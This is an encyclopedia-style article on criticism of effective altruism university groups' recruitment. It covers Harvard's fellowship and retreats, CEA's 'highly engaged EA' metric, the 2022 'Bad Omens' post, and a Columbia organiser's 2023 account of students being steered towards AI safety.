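# Criticism of how effective altruism university groups recruit students

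## How effective altruism groups recruit students

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. It grew up in the early 2010s around the philosopher Will MacAskill. Its best-known early advice was that donors should compare what different charities achieve per dollar, and that they may well find that malaria medicine for children in poor countries does more good than a gift closer to home. Members also compare the world's problems to decide which most deserve their effort, which they call cause prioritisation. Some choose global health or factory farming. Others choose longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and many of them focus on AI safety, which is work to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction.

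The effective altruism movement does much of its recruiting at universities, through student-run groups. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) advises, mentors and partly funds these groups but does not run them. In 2024 its Organiser Support Programme worked with 189 organisers from 34 countries. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25 per cent during 2025, after two years of moderate decline. Members call recruiting, teaching and retaining people "community building".

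Since 2022, former organisers, students who kept their distance and journalists have accused the groups of treating newcomers as entries in a recruitment funnel, steering them towards AI safety and rewarding agreement. Organisers reply that they offer ideas and practical help to people who already want to do good. Most testimony on either side comes from a few selective universities. Outside reporters have described Harvard most fully.

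### From first pitch to career

Scott and Wall-Feng interviewed members of Harvard's undergraduate effective altruism group between September 2022 and spring 2023 for *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, an article in the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*. Nikola Jurkovic, then the group's president, guessed that 20 to 50 students took part regularly. Dozens more were in its introductory courses and hundreds on its mailing lists.

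A student may first meet an effective altruism (EA) group at a stall, on a mailing list or through a friend. At Harvard, word of mouth was the main route. In December 2021 Jurkovic posted advice on pitching EA "organically". In his sample dialogue, someone asks what he wants to study, and he answers that he is looking for the subject that would let him have the best impact. If the other person's enthusiasm holds or grows, he suggests a reading group or an introductory fellowship. An organiser may really be choosing a degree this way, so the answer need not be insincere, but the other person does not know that the organiser has planned a next step.

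The introductory fellowship is a discussion course on EA ideas that lasts about seven or eight weeks. Harvard and Columbia call theirs the Arete Fellowship. Harvard's lasts seven weeks, and Daniela Shuman, one of its two chairs, thought about 40 students took it in the autumn of 2022. Each week covers a different topic, with global health in week two, animal welfare in week four and longtermism in week five. Scott and Wall-Feng sat in on week two, when two student leaders went over terms from the readings with four fellows, one of whom joined late. "Counterfactual impact" means the difference between what happens if you act and what happens if you don't. An extra volunteer at a well-staffed soup kitchen has very little, because somebody else would have served the soup. The fellows also learned to compare problems by their importance (how big the problem is), tractability (how much good a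 given effort does) and neglectedness (how few others are working on it).

The leaders then asked each fellow which of four charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, they would give to. One fellow chose the fourth on the list, which pays caregivers in Nigeria to have babies vaccinated, over the malaria charities at the top. The group didn't settle whether personal interests should affect the choice of problem. The two reporters felt the session was most like a class section. This is some evidence in the organisers' favour, but the other chair had suggested that week for the visit after some discussion, and global health is the least contentious part of the syllabus.

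At the end, each fellow gets a $10 voucher to give to charity. Harvard's group held no general meetings, so students who wanted to stay involved had to join a side group, where the choice of causes was narrower. Zazie Huml, one of four board members, recalled that when Huml joined, there was no major initiative in global health or development and only a couple of people were concerned with animals. The group "was only focused on longtermism and AI", Huml said. Jurkovic said that "we try not to present unfairly biased opinions towards any particular world problem", and that the group gives students facts and decision-making tools so they can judge for themselves. He also guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on anything else.

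Both accounts can be true, because a syllabus may give each cause its own week while most of the projects available afterwards belong to one cause. Huml's account is one person's memory, but Jurkovic's guess about numbers supports it. The group still allowed projects on other causes. Huml had decided that this was not their community until someone in the group told them that the group would support them if they took the initiative. They then led several global health projects, including a study of the sources of lead exposure in poorer countries.

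One-to-one talks are a regular part of recruitment, and they often turn to careers. Several Harvard members cited 80,000 hours, roughly the length of a working life. Shuman described the group's main purpose as "getting high-potential individuals into careers" spent on the problems EA ranks highest. Jōsh Mysoré, a first-year who had finished the fellowship, told the *Crimson* that he loved poetry but planned to study computer science and linguistics because he did not think poetry would do people good. He added that he had joined EA to challenge his humanist views and might change his mind again.

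The next step is a retreat, which the Centre for Effective Altruism describes in its guide for organisers as two or more days together, typically outside the city. It attributes much of the value to having people in one place with food. Some retreats directly follow the course. *Midwest EA's Next Steps Retreat Post-Mortem* describes a weekend in April 2022 for students from four universities who had recently completed a fellowship. In the same year, Harvard's fellows and the university-wide EA group went to Essex Woods, an hour north of campus, partly on a grant from Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder of student organisers. The venue charges about $5,000 a night. The schedule included workshops, games, a hot tub and "Hamming circles", in which three to five people spend 20 minutes on each member's problem. Organisers afterwards asked attendees how uncomfortable the spending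 had made them.

Two nights at that rate come to $10,000 for the venue alone, which is not unusual for the movement, though it sounds lavish for a student club. *We Ran the First West Coast EA Retreat* reports spending about $15,000, mostly on three rented homes for housing, of which CEA paid $13,000. At least 43 people attended, based on the number who filled in a feedback form, so the retreat cost at most about $350 per person.

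Students also attend EA Global, CEA's conference series, where they meet people who already work on these problems. Admission is mildly selective. The CEA Groups Team reported that the conferences accepted about three quarters of undergraduate applicants in 2024, and that the 2025 Bay Area conference accepted about half of first-time undergraduate applicants.

A student who has come this far may change career plans, or start recruiting others. Shuman was chair of the Arete Fellowship when the *Crimson* interviewed her, a year after she had taken it herself, and Mysoré was thinking of leading a discussion group. Some senior figures urged students to become recruiters. Buck Shlegeris, then a manager of a fund for EA community building, wrote that if a student was suited to organising and their group was short of staff, there was an 80 per cent chance that the best use of their undergraduate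 degree would include at least a full-time year's worth of organising.

### Whom CEA counted, and why

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) measured a group's success by counting the people who became "highly-engaged EAs". It explained this measure most fully when it announced the Campus Specialist programme, a scheme to employ full-time organisers at leading universities. The programme ended in 2022. In the discussion under the announcement, a member of CEA's programme team defined highly-engaged EAs as people who "have a good understanding of EA principles, show high quality reasoning" and take significant actions, such as making career plans, based on those principles. Each specialist was to help at least eight people a year become highly engaged. The team's "guiding star" was to create as many highly-engaged EAs as possible for each full-time member of staff.

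Action is by far the easiest of the three conditions to observe. *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, a 2022 census of groups, counted people as deeply engaged if they had spent 100 hours with EA content and taken significant action. Hours are easier to measure than the quality of someone's reasoning, and critics argued in 2022 that organisers who try to raise such a count end up favouring students who agree quickly.

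The reason for counting was the estimated value of each highly engaged alumnus of a campus group. CEA supposed that each one creates $2 million of additional value a year over a 40-year career, which is worth about $10 million today if future value is discounted at 20 per cent a year. CEA hoped its best specialists would help to produce ten such people annually. Together, the ten would be worth about $100 million, or a little over $80 million if their work starts a year late. CEA's own figure was around $80 million, but it warned that the true sum would be several times lower because some of the ten would have joined EA or done useful work anyway.

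This calculation depends almost entirely on the $2 million figure, which CEA supported with a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers-advice organisation, of what people in the most impactful roles achieve. Even if the figure were cut to a tenth, and the result divided by five to account for people who would have got there anyway, a year of organising would still be worth $1.6 million, against a starting salary in the United States of $66,900 to $80,000. The conclusion is more vulnerable if people who meet the definition do not go on to do unusually valuable work.

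The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept the measure after the programme closed. Its *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* set a yearly target for each group in a later pilot at ten universities. The target was at least eight new highly engaged people and at least 50 students completing introductory fellowships, or roughly one highly engaged person for every six students who finish.

### The organisers' case

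One argument for recruiting at universities is that students are asking what they care about, and most will never again weigh so many possible careers. *The Importance of Building EA Communities at Universities*, a set of slides for a talk, calls these years a "critical window" and compares the movement's efforts with those of McKinsey, a consultancy said to spend about $1 million per campus each year. A related argument is that if employers with no particular claim to do good compete this hard for graduates, someone should also tell students about careers focused on doing good.

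CEA also had evidence from a survey in which Open Philanthropy questioned 217 people it expected to have especially valuable careers from a longtermist point of view. On average, respondents had first encountered EA or related ideas at about college age, and they listed local groups more often than anything else among the things that had most helped them have an impact. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the impact that respondents credited to groups of any kind.

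*Announcing Open Phil's University Group Organizer and Century Fellowships*, by Open Philanthropy's Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, reports that survey respondents gave EA groups 6–7 per cent of the credit they assigned to all EA and related sources. Two thirds to three quarters of that went to student groups, which therefore earned about 4 or 5 per cent of the credit, a modest but real contribution. Because the survey started from people who had turned out as the funder hoped, it cannot show how many others went through the same groups and gained nothing from them, or left with a poor opinion of EA.

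Organisers justify spending money on recruitment by arguing that some problems lack people more than funds. Trevor Levin, co-president of the university-wide group at Harvard, named AI safety as the extreme case and compared spending on retreats to a company's spending on recruitment. He first described the question as how to convert money into people, but immediately took that back because it made him sound as if he had a budget and was looking for a way to use it. He believed that people can take up EA principles much faster in a good setting, as much as 100 times faster according to one of his posts.

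Levin had argued for retreats at length in 2022. He said that many students already partly agree with EA but do not act on it. In his view, a discussion course does not change this because it resembles a class, where students are used to discussing ideas without acting on them. Career choices are also tied to a person's identity, he argued, so changing them takes unhurried thought and the company of others who have done it, and a retreat provides both. He therefore advised holding one early in the term, with plenty of time for one-to-one conversation, something "structured" and emotional, and a mix of newcomers and "moderately charismatic people" who already use EA principles to make decisions. He acknowledged that most of the important thinking at a retreat is social and emotional, but denied that this is manipulation, because attendees get the time to "move closer to the values they previously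 already wanted to live by".

This is persuasive in the case of a student who has long meant to do something about global poverty and keeps putting it off. It is less persuasive for someone who arrives curious and undecided, because the weekend can give that person a new conviction rather than help them act on one they already held. Levin relied mostly on stories of people who had changed their plans, and those who felt pushed are unlikely to have told him. By August 2023 he no longer endorsed the post as written, and partly accepted a former Columbia organiser's criticism of retreats.

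### What organisers earn

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2022 it started a fellowship that pays people to run university groups focused on EA, AI safety and related subjects. The autumn 2022 round totaled $3.1 million, an average of about $26,700 for each of 116 recipients, three of whom were Harvard students. That round made up more than half of the roughly $5.87 million Open Philanthropy had recommended under the fellowship by April 2024.

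The *Washington Post* reported in 2023, in a story that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, that an undergraduate leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, another $14,500 towards health insurance and a group budget of up to $100,000. The $80,000 was the top of Open Philanthropy's range for American undergraduates organising full-time, which began at $45,000. Open Philanthropy scaled the sum down for part-timers, so someone working 15 hours of a 40-hour week would have earned between about $17,000 and $30,000 over a full year. Open Philanthropy later stated that most grants went to people, largely students, who worked 15 hours a week or less. By then it was quoting part-time undergraduates $21 to $27 an hour.

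The other two figures are less accurate. The insurance money was $14,050, and only full-time fellows in the United States received it. Group expenses were commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year. The $100,000 matches the terms of Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, a separate and more selective award, so the *Post* seems to have treated two programmes as one.

Zabel argued for paying organisers well because they do demanding work at a young age, without full-time managers, and the good ones have other offers. She was fairly confident that raising the rate from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth the money if it made a very strong group, rather than a middling one, 5 percentage points more likely. She also recognised that generous pay might look frivolous and attract people who did not share the funder's goals. Bergal preferred a small core of members with good discussions to a constant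 effort to attract more people, and thought ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas were riskier than unambitious ones. By the time of their announcement in August 2022, the fellowship had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly. The money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget, although groups focused mainly on the present day could also apply.

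## The 2022 post "Bad Omens" and the students who stayed away

In May 2022, as money and energy poured into student groups, Hawking (2022) argued in *Bad omens in current community building* that the groups were driving away some of the people the movement most needed. Hawking is a pseudonym, and his profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where he posted, reads "Pseudonymous pseudo-EA". He does not name his university, so its organisers could not respond to his description of their group.

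"Bad Omens" begins with the experiences of its writer and four of his friends. One friend went to an introductory talk, liked the way of thinking and now works in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends. She still asks herself what an EA would do when she faces a big ethical question. But she didn't join, because the talk and the movement's reputation gave her the impression that she couldn't be only partly involved. A second friend, at another university, took the introductory fellowship. When the organisers invited criticism in the first session, he gave some. They thanked him, offered no satisfying reply and then built on the claims he had disputed.

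A third friend works in statistics and hopes to give some of his income to charity. He calls EA a cult, although as far as Hawking knows, he has never been to an EA event. The fourth has just started working on one of the movement's present-day causes. She lives in a city full of EAs but has never come across an event in her area.

Hawking himself had known about EA for years when he arrived at university. His local group advertised walks with a committee member, who would talk about EA and give careers advice. Every student society was trying to look friendly, but this one seemed to be trying too hard, and it reminded him of student religious groups. When he asked around, people told him that EA wanted to trick him into signing away his future income, and he kept away. He came to agree with EA's ideas only later, through older members who never tried to convert him.

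These stories don't all support the same complaint. Only the second friend describes organisers handling a session badly. The third friend seems to have relied on reputation alone, as Hawking largely did, and the fourth might have joined if somebody had invited her. One of Hawking's readers thought the first friend was a success for the group, since she heard the talk and then went into valuable work. Another reader, who founded Yale's group in 2014 and wrote all its messages alone, with no link to the wider movement, still met plenty of people who thought EA wanted their money. So some of the suspicion would exist without any recruitment strategy.

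### Scripts, contact records and new organisers

Hawking's most concrete complaint was that organisers introduced EA by reading from prepared scripts. One of his friends said he would "run far" from anyone who tried to recruit him with a speech somebody else had written, even for a harmless group. When a reader asked for an example, another commenter linked to a ready-made transcript of an introductory talk from the Global Challenges Project, which supports EA groups, and to slides with a suggested script on a resource site for EA groups. Both encouraged organisers to adapt the text. One reader had imagined someone reciting lines in a private conversation, and saw nothing wrong with a standard talk. A commenter replied that organisers used scripts in small discussions too. A script is much odder in a discussion than in a talk, but the links are evidence only of scripts for talks.

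He also objected to organisers who, without asking, recorded details of one-to-one conversations in a CRM, the kind of database sales teams use to track customers. Several readers defended the databases. Student newspapers track who has written enough articles to join the staff, and a former sorority recruiter said sororities keep a similar list, called a "Potential New Member Sheet". But the same commenter now helps run a group that discusses sensitive subjects, where the organisers ask before taking notes and explain who they want to share them with. Another reader thought keeping such records in secret was borderline illegal in Europe, then backed down when someone questioned the legal claim. Whatever the law, a list of who came to which event is quite different from notes on what a first-year said during a friendly walk. Asking permission takes almost no effort, so this is the easiest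 of Hawking's complaints to fix.

A broader worry was that organisers tried to persuade people instead of explaining ideas to them. One told him that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. A commenter replied that there is nothing wrong with persuasion, since people who think something is important ought to argue for it. In this commenter's view, the organisers' real failing was that they had no answers to objections. That is a fair diagnosis of the second friend's course, but it doesn't excuse the "moves", because students can't examine a tactic the organiser keeps private the way they can examine an argument.

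Finally, Hawking found it odd that people who had known about EA for less than a year were running groups. The facts support him, since CEA's University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP), which mentors organisers of new groups, required only that one organiser had spent 25 hours with EA ideas, about as long as an introductory fellowship takes. A member of the UGAP team replied in the comments that this was a minimum, that CEA screened applicants further, and that some "really great organizers" had come straight from the introductory course.

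### How a count could push sceptics out

Hawking thought the count of highly engaged EAs was a common cause of these habits. He supposed that the leaders who promoted community building had pictured a larger movement full of committed people who also reasoned well and worked well together. An undergraduate who hears the plan second-hand won't fill in those details. The student learns roughly that they should make other people enthusiastic and that they will be judged by how many are highly engaged at the end of the year. CEA had expanded its explanation of the highly engaged EA on its strategy page in the months before Hawking posted.

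This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. A group that thinks clearly and helps its members will probably produce some highly engaged people, so their number is a reasonable sign of the group's health until organisers aim to raise it and find easier ways to do so.

The easiest way for an organiser to get more highly engaged people is to spend time on students who agree quickly. Hawking illustrates this with two imaginary students at their first fellowship session. Alice has talked to communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and the alt-right, and she is used to hearing arguments she can't immediately answer. She disputes some of the assumptions. The facilitators thank her and carry on as before, and she is unimpressed. Bob has come to university feeling aimless and would secretly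 like someone to tell him what to do with his life. The session offers him important work and a close group of friends. He isn't sure the arguments are right and doesn't know how he would tell, but he would like them to be, so the organiser will talk to him rather than to Alice.

Nobody notices this loss, because Alice just stops coming. Organisers rarely learn why someone left, and a person who found them too zealous has reason to give a vague excuse. Some people in Bob's position become organisers and recruit others the way they were recruited. Hawking imagines a method that yields ten highly engaged people a year, two of whom become organisers. If each organiser serves for one year, the number using the method doubles annually and reaches 16 in the fifth year. Fast growth also means that most members are new, and so less able to see what has gone wrong.

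As an invented example, suppose that 40 Bobs and 20 Alices come to a group each year, and its organiser has 120 hours to talk to them. A Bob becomes highly engaged after 5 hours of conversation and an Alice after 20. In the first year the organiser divides the time equally and ends up with 12 highly engaged Bobs and 3 Alices, a total of 15. In the second year the organiser wants a better result, so spends all 120 hours on Bobs and ends up with 24. The total has risen by 60 per cent, but it no longer includes any sceptics. If the next organisers come from those 24, they will all be Bobs.

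On these figures, gaining three Alices means losing 12 Bobs, so the second year is worse only if one Alice is worth more than four Bobs. Goodhart's law doesn't determine that value, and Hawking gives separate reasons for recruiting sceptics. At a recent forum, the movement's leaders had ranked five kinds of talent above technical skill in AI, including management, policy expertise and the ability to work out what matters most. He suspected that people with some of these talents are slower to join. A commenter pointed out that the ranking was nearly three years old. Hawking also claimed that the best AI safety researchers have unusually good epistemics, the movement's word for how well people form and test beliefs. His best reason is that most groups in history have been badly wrong about something, so EA probably is too, and it needs people who would notice. One such person could be worth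 far more than four Bobs, but nobody knows how likely a given Alice is to be one.

### Hawking's remedies

His first piece of advice was to stop thinking about producing highly engaged EAs. He wanted senior people to look harder at organisers who report many of them, and to coach and monitor those organisers as well as praise them. He said organisers should ask whom each activity might put off. They should also seek out criticism and reward it publicly, perhaps by offering pizza to students who dropped out of a fellowship if they explain why. They shouldn't make friendship or respect depend on saying that AI safety matters, or people will say it for that reason. He also suggested a "red team", an organisation that would look for faults in CEA's strategy and in the work of individual groups.

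His best-known suggestion is to avoid any practice that many people would find creepy if they knew about it. Because some organisers had stopped noticing what looks strange, he told them to ask a few friends outside EA before trying anything new. The rule works well against practices that depend on students not knowing about them, such as the secret notes and the planned "moves", but it wouldn't have helped with the walks that put Hawking off, since the group advertised those openly. CEA later advised organisers against salesmanship, and one commenter knew of a recruiting effort in which people had cited the post internally as a description of what they might do by accident and should work hard to avoid.

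### What organisers and other readers disputed

James of the Global Challenges Project gave the fullest reply. He endorsed all of Hawking's advice and agreed that organisers favour people who already agree with them, but he disagreed about the cause. In his experience, most organisers had a few hours a week to spare from their degrees, found the work stressful and talked to whoever was easiest to talk to. He thought CEA's definition was too vague to aim at, and that most groups were "small, somewhat chaotically run" and not good at optimising for anything. He had not come across much pressure from funders to raise the count, and asked for anecdotes to the contrary.

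In the invented example, a tired organiser would make the same choice as an ambitious one, and the group would lose students like Alice either way. James's reply therefore changes the remedy but not the harm Hawking described. CEA should drop the count if it is to blame, but doing so will achieve little if organisers simply lack time. James concluded that groups might need more resources. Hawking would have had doubts about that, given his views on fast growth.

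Others backed James on the facts. One commenter had recently talked to organisers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, who described their aims as good research, jobs and new projects rather than engagement, though they might have talked differently to someone else. The founder of Yale's group had seen discussions of more than 100 candidates for EA jobs and funding, where how people thought usually mattered more than whether they agreed with the movement. Another reader, with only about five cases to go on, doubted that this applied to hiring community builders, where friendliness and productivity seemed to count for more. These hires matter most to Hawking's argument because organisers choose whom to spend time on.

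Another objection was that Alice and Bob are "the merest speculation". The commenter wrote that one could as easily invent Cindy and Dennis, and have the independent sceptic join EA while the aimless believer wanders off to another stall. This is correct, and Hawking himself had called his model speculative. Still, Alice's session closely resembles what happened to his second friend, and a former facilitator admitted in the comments to having perhaps run sessions like it. The post offers less evidence for Bob. The closest real example appeared in 2023, when a former Columbia organiser who had reread Hawking's criticisms expressed regret at having accepted the case for AI safety so readily. These examples don't show how common either type is.

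One commenter with about five years' experience of community organising, who had also run recruitment for a sorority, thought Hawking had misidentified the problem. The commenter said that scripted one-to-one talks, contact databases, asking new members to lead and measuring success by recruits are all standard practice, and that EA groups were doing them badly. The commenter could not say exactly what the groups were doing wrong, but noted that EA is unusual in asking people to change their careers without a clear offer in return. That weakens the comparison with a sorority. A student who accepts a walk and some careers advice may not know that the group is recruiting or what they would be joining, whereas someone who goes to a sorority's recruitment events knows both.

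One commenter argued for accepting some of the suspicion. People who recoil from free books and talk of humanity's future reason that anyone who puts so much into recruiting them must want a lot back. The commenter thought they were basically right, and that the movement could become more welcoming but would still alienate some people if it was honest about what it hopes for from its keenest members. This seems right about people who dislike what EA asks of them, but it doesn't cover people like the second friend, who raised an objection and never got an answer.

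### "Cult" remarks at a freshers' fair

Someone who had worked in community building in Cambridge since 2015 gave the nearest thing to a count of the people who walk away. At that year's freshers' fair, where student societies recruit new members, an affiliated group without the EA name happened to have a table just beyond the EA one. People at that table overheard about ten groups of three discussing whether EA was a cult after leaving the EA table. Between 2,000 and 3,000 people attended the fair, so these thirty or so were 1 to 1.5 per cent of the total.

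The percentage means very little. Most of those thousands may never have stopped at the EA table, and the listeners could hear only what people said nearby, so the share among students who did stop might be much higher. Nobody listened to what students said as they left the other stalls, though. The organiser also thought many of the thirty had come across EA before, so the table may not have given them the idea.

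Another commenter was reluctant to learn much from "a few 18 year olds" who had spent a few minutes at a fair, and preferred to hear from capable people who had thought hard about EA and decided against it. The organiser replied that Cambridge students often go on to influential careers, that not everyone at the fair was a first-year, and that such remarks spread to others.

The organiser had also asked a couple of friends of friends outside EA about the word "cult". They said that membership seemed all or nothing and that the free books, written by long-standing members, felt like doctrine. Someone who had worked for EA London in 2018 remembered the free books being compared to free Bibles. A Boston organiser lends books at meetups instead, which costs less and suggests that readers are expected to finish with them eventually.

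### What CEA counted in autumn 2022

Part of the dispute over the count can be checked against *Retrospective* (Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon, 2023), CEA's report on the next round of UGAP. CEA was still counting highly engaged EAs nine months after Hawking's post. The report covers August to December 2022, when 63 mostly new groups in 21 countries completed the programme and 112 organisers received mentoring.

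CEA got the figure by asking organisers how many of their members met the definition. Only 27 groups answered. They reported 104 to 119 highly engaged people in total, of whom 55 to 66 had become highly engaged that semester, or just over two per group. CEA thought organisers tended to overestimate, and cut the number to a "very, very rough guess" of 15 to 25 people who would not have become highly engaged without their group. It did not explain how it chose the size of the cut. If the guess refers to the 27 groups that answered, as it seems to, it comes to less than one person per group. It also measures the effect of having a group at all, although CEA was reviewing the effect of UGAP. Of the 20 organisers who described what they would have done without the programme, ten said their semester would have looked the same or very similar.

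CEA acknowledged that the measure's definition did not specify which actions counted as significant, that organisers interpreted it very differently, and that the measure did not capture the "vibe" of a group. CEA called it the best metric it had at the time, but said it was looking for alternatives and was wary of optimising for quantity. It had also asked organisers to test students' understanding of EA at the end of the fellowship, though it admitted that the questions were fairly easy. CEA was still "quite happy" with the number of highly engaged people, given that the round had taken the equivalent of 0.9 full-time employees to run.

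Hawking was therefore right that CEA used the count to judge its work. James's doubts about whether organisers were chasing it also look reasonable, because more than half of the groups gave no figure, which seems unlikely if they were under heavy pressure to produce a high one (although groups with nothing to report may have left the question blank). The report doesn't support either of them on the students who drift away, because CEA published no figure for how many left because they disagreed. Almost 4,000 people attended the groups' events over the previous year, and almost 700 completed an introductory fellowship in 2022, but most of the rest may just have come to one talk out of curiosity.

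## Columbia and Stanford in 2023, and the pull towards AI safety

In August 2023 Dave Banerjee, a student who had run Columbia's effective altruism group for a year, explained in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* why he was leaving the movement. Unlike Hawking, he wrote under his own name about practices he had encountered as a newcomer and then used as president. He admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he had intended, and that he knew other groups only from talking to organisers at selective American universities.

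As a first-year he heard a rumour that the group was a cult, which intrigued him. A friend came back from the introductory fellowship each week with something new to tell him, and in the spring he enrolled and loved it. When he asked how to get more involved, the organisers told him about EA Global in San Francisco and a retreat for longtermist community builders. Three months after joining, he was in California. He had about thirty one-to-one conversations at the conference and felt welcome, but at the retreat he was lost. People discussed ideas he had never come across, and he nodded and occasionally said it made sense. He knew that no single conversation should change his mind much, but almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it.

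He became president shortly afterwards. It took him several months to "sober up", as he put it, and rereading criticisms of the movement, including "Bad Omens", persuaded him that his own poor reasoning had misled him. He complained that the fellowship and the approval of other members favour students who settle on AI safety, that retreats weaken people's judgement, and that organisers earn too much.

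### Why so many members choose AI safety

Banerjee wrote that every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, except for people already committed to animal welfare and people with a strong background in biology, who went into preventing pandemics. He explained this with a parody of the fellowship. In the early weeks, the facilitator is cheerfully enthusiastic about charities and animals. The facilitator then introduces human extinction, longtermism and AI, and tells everyone to take these more seriously than anything before. In a later week, the facilitator asks for the students' own opinions and lectures anyone who criticises EA. Banerjee said he was exaggerating, but he thought that the students who stay really are those who were persuaded by the later weeks, while those who preferred global health or animals may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that EA has no place for them.

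People also rewarded him socially for saying he was a longtermist who cared about AI safety, and he didn't need to give reasons. Once he had doubts, he had to explain why he "dissented". Some commenters had the opposite experience, and remembered senior EAs pressing them hard on why they worried about AI. One suggested that the fault lay more with students and group leaders, who let weak arguments pass in casual conversation. Another had met a fairly new member of a university group who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause, but who, when asked for their actual priority, said mental health. Students like this make a group look more successful at changing minds than it is.

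Will MacAskill, one of the movement's central figures, replied that he too had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI, and worried that he would think very differently if he had landed in another social circle. He wrote that local groups can make this worse because organisers want to succeed, and it is much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. Hawking's argument about counting highly engaged EAs is similar. MacAskill added that leading researchers are often less certain than "the vibe" suggests.

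Banerjee's most specific evidence comes from a cohort of five students whose fellowship he led. In the last week, he asked them which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI, and he later thought something had probably gone wrong in how they reached that conclusion. At the time, though, he pushed those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and didn't follow up with the other three.

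A commenter objected that two in five isn't strong evidence of groupthink. The figure is almost useless for measuring how the course changes students' opinions. With so few students, the true share choosing AI safety could be anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent (a 95 per cent range), and Banerjee didn't say what the five had believed at the start. Three of them also didn't choose AI safety, despite going through what he called a "factory". His account is much better evidence of what organisers do afterwards, because he encouraged only the two students who chose AI safety. If only those two had stayed, the group would have gained only AI safety supporters from the cohort, even if the course had changed no one's mind.

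Another commenter challenged Banerjee's claim that it is shaky to finish the fellowship with any non-mainstream cause as one's top priority. The commenter asked whether students also need a background in climate science before they can choose climate change, and argued that favouring mainstream causes defers to wider society, which doesn't pick its causes very reliably either. This is a good objection, because a student who still names climate change after seven weeks may have got that view from the news.

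The standard also shifts with public opinion. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* reported 3,700 applicants for fellowships in AI safety and public policy. A student who picks AI safety today is much closer to the mainstream than Banerjee's two students were, but hasn't necessarily reasoned any better. The commenter who questioned the two-in-five figure proposed asking whether students can explain their reasons in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard, a fairer test that works for any cause in any year.

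### Persuasion or selection

Banerjee suspected that he was overestimating how much facilitators influence people. He wrote that students become highly engaged mainly because they already saw the world much as EA does. If so, the fellowship selects like-minded students more than it changes students' minds. Selection can still produce a group that cares about only one cause, even if no one was persuaded to.

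From outside, it is hard to tell whether a fellowship changed students' minds or whether those who disagreed left. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 students start a fellowship at each of two universities, and 20 in each group already think AI safety is the top problem. At the first university, everybody stays and 40 of the other 80 change their minds, so 60 per cent of the members end up favouring AI safety. At the second, nobody changes their mind, but 15 of the 20 stay and only 10 of the 80 do, so 15 of the remaining 25 members favour AI safety, which is also 60 per cent.

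To find out which had happened, organisers would have to ask every student, including those who dropped out, about their priorities before the first session, at the end and some months later. The survey should be anonymous, or students will give the answer they think they should give. A record of whom the organisers invited to retreats and conferences would show how much of the sorting they did themselves.

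Even then, some students would have changed their minds without the fellowship. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and plenty of people who had never met an EA began to worry about AI. A group with more applicants than places could admit students by lottery and compare them with those it turned away. There is nothing wrong with changing your mind for good reasons, so the group should also ask each student for the best argument against their own view. One commenter asked a few people in AI jobs within EA for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none had much of an answer.

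The comments offer anecdotes and guesses, but no measurements, about whether the trouble comes from the curriculum or from how people behave towards each other. A facilitator of the movement's online fellowship, where students have no campus group to impress, said that participants went on to AI safety, climate change, pandemic work and founding charities. A member of CEA's online programmes team likewise guessed that much of the trouble was social. But a new organiser who had come from vegan advocacy thought the curriculum could put people off by itself. The organiser's own fellowship had spent one week on longtermism, and the organiser thought three might have seemed too strange.

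Banerjee planned to spend the following year working out his own priorities. *Dave Banerjee*, a profile from the AI safety research programme MATS, describes a researcher with a Columbia computer science degree who works on the risk that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. This is probably the same person, and if so, he ended up quite near the cause he had adopted at the retreat. That would be consistent with his post, in which he accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem but objected to how students came to believe it. It would also fit his caveat about selection, since a computer science student was always a likely recruit.

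A commenter from another, unnamed university described an experience "almost identical" to the one at Columbia. This person had helped to restart a club and meant to lead it, but left because the others wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. Members who prioritised AI safety found it easier to get money and to gain recognition from senior people in the city's group. The commenter was "quite certain" that pretending to share that priority would have brought funding from CEA, but never tried it.

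An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of this and suggested "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" as a more accurate title. Waterloo's group ran no introductory fellowship, paid nobody and worked on projects such as a cheap air purifier. Its example is therefore little evidence about groups that do run fellowships, but it shows that a group can manage without the practices Banerjee disliked. Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, told Banerjee he was "certainly not alone". Her team was also worried about epistemics, and its most common reason for turning groups down was that their organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding them.

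### What retreats do to judgement

Banerjee claimed that retreats disable people's "epistemic immune system". Newcomers in an unfamiliar place avoid disagreeing with the organisers because they don't want to stand out. For five days they hear confident claims about subjects they know little about. They can't go away and read the counterarguments, because the retreat is meant for talking to people, so they end up trusting whoever is talking. Those who read the counterarguments afterwards already hold a strong belief and have to argue themselves out of it.

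There is another reason to distrust what he learned in California. A retreat for longtermist community builders will mostly attract longtermists, so a visitor would hear nearly everyone endorse longtermism whether or not it was right. Ten people agreeing is therefore little more evidence than one, although in the room it feels like ten separate confirmations.

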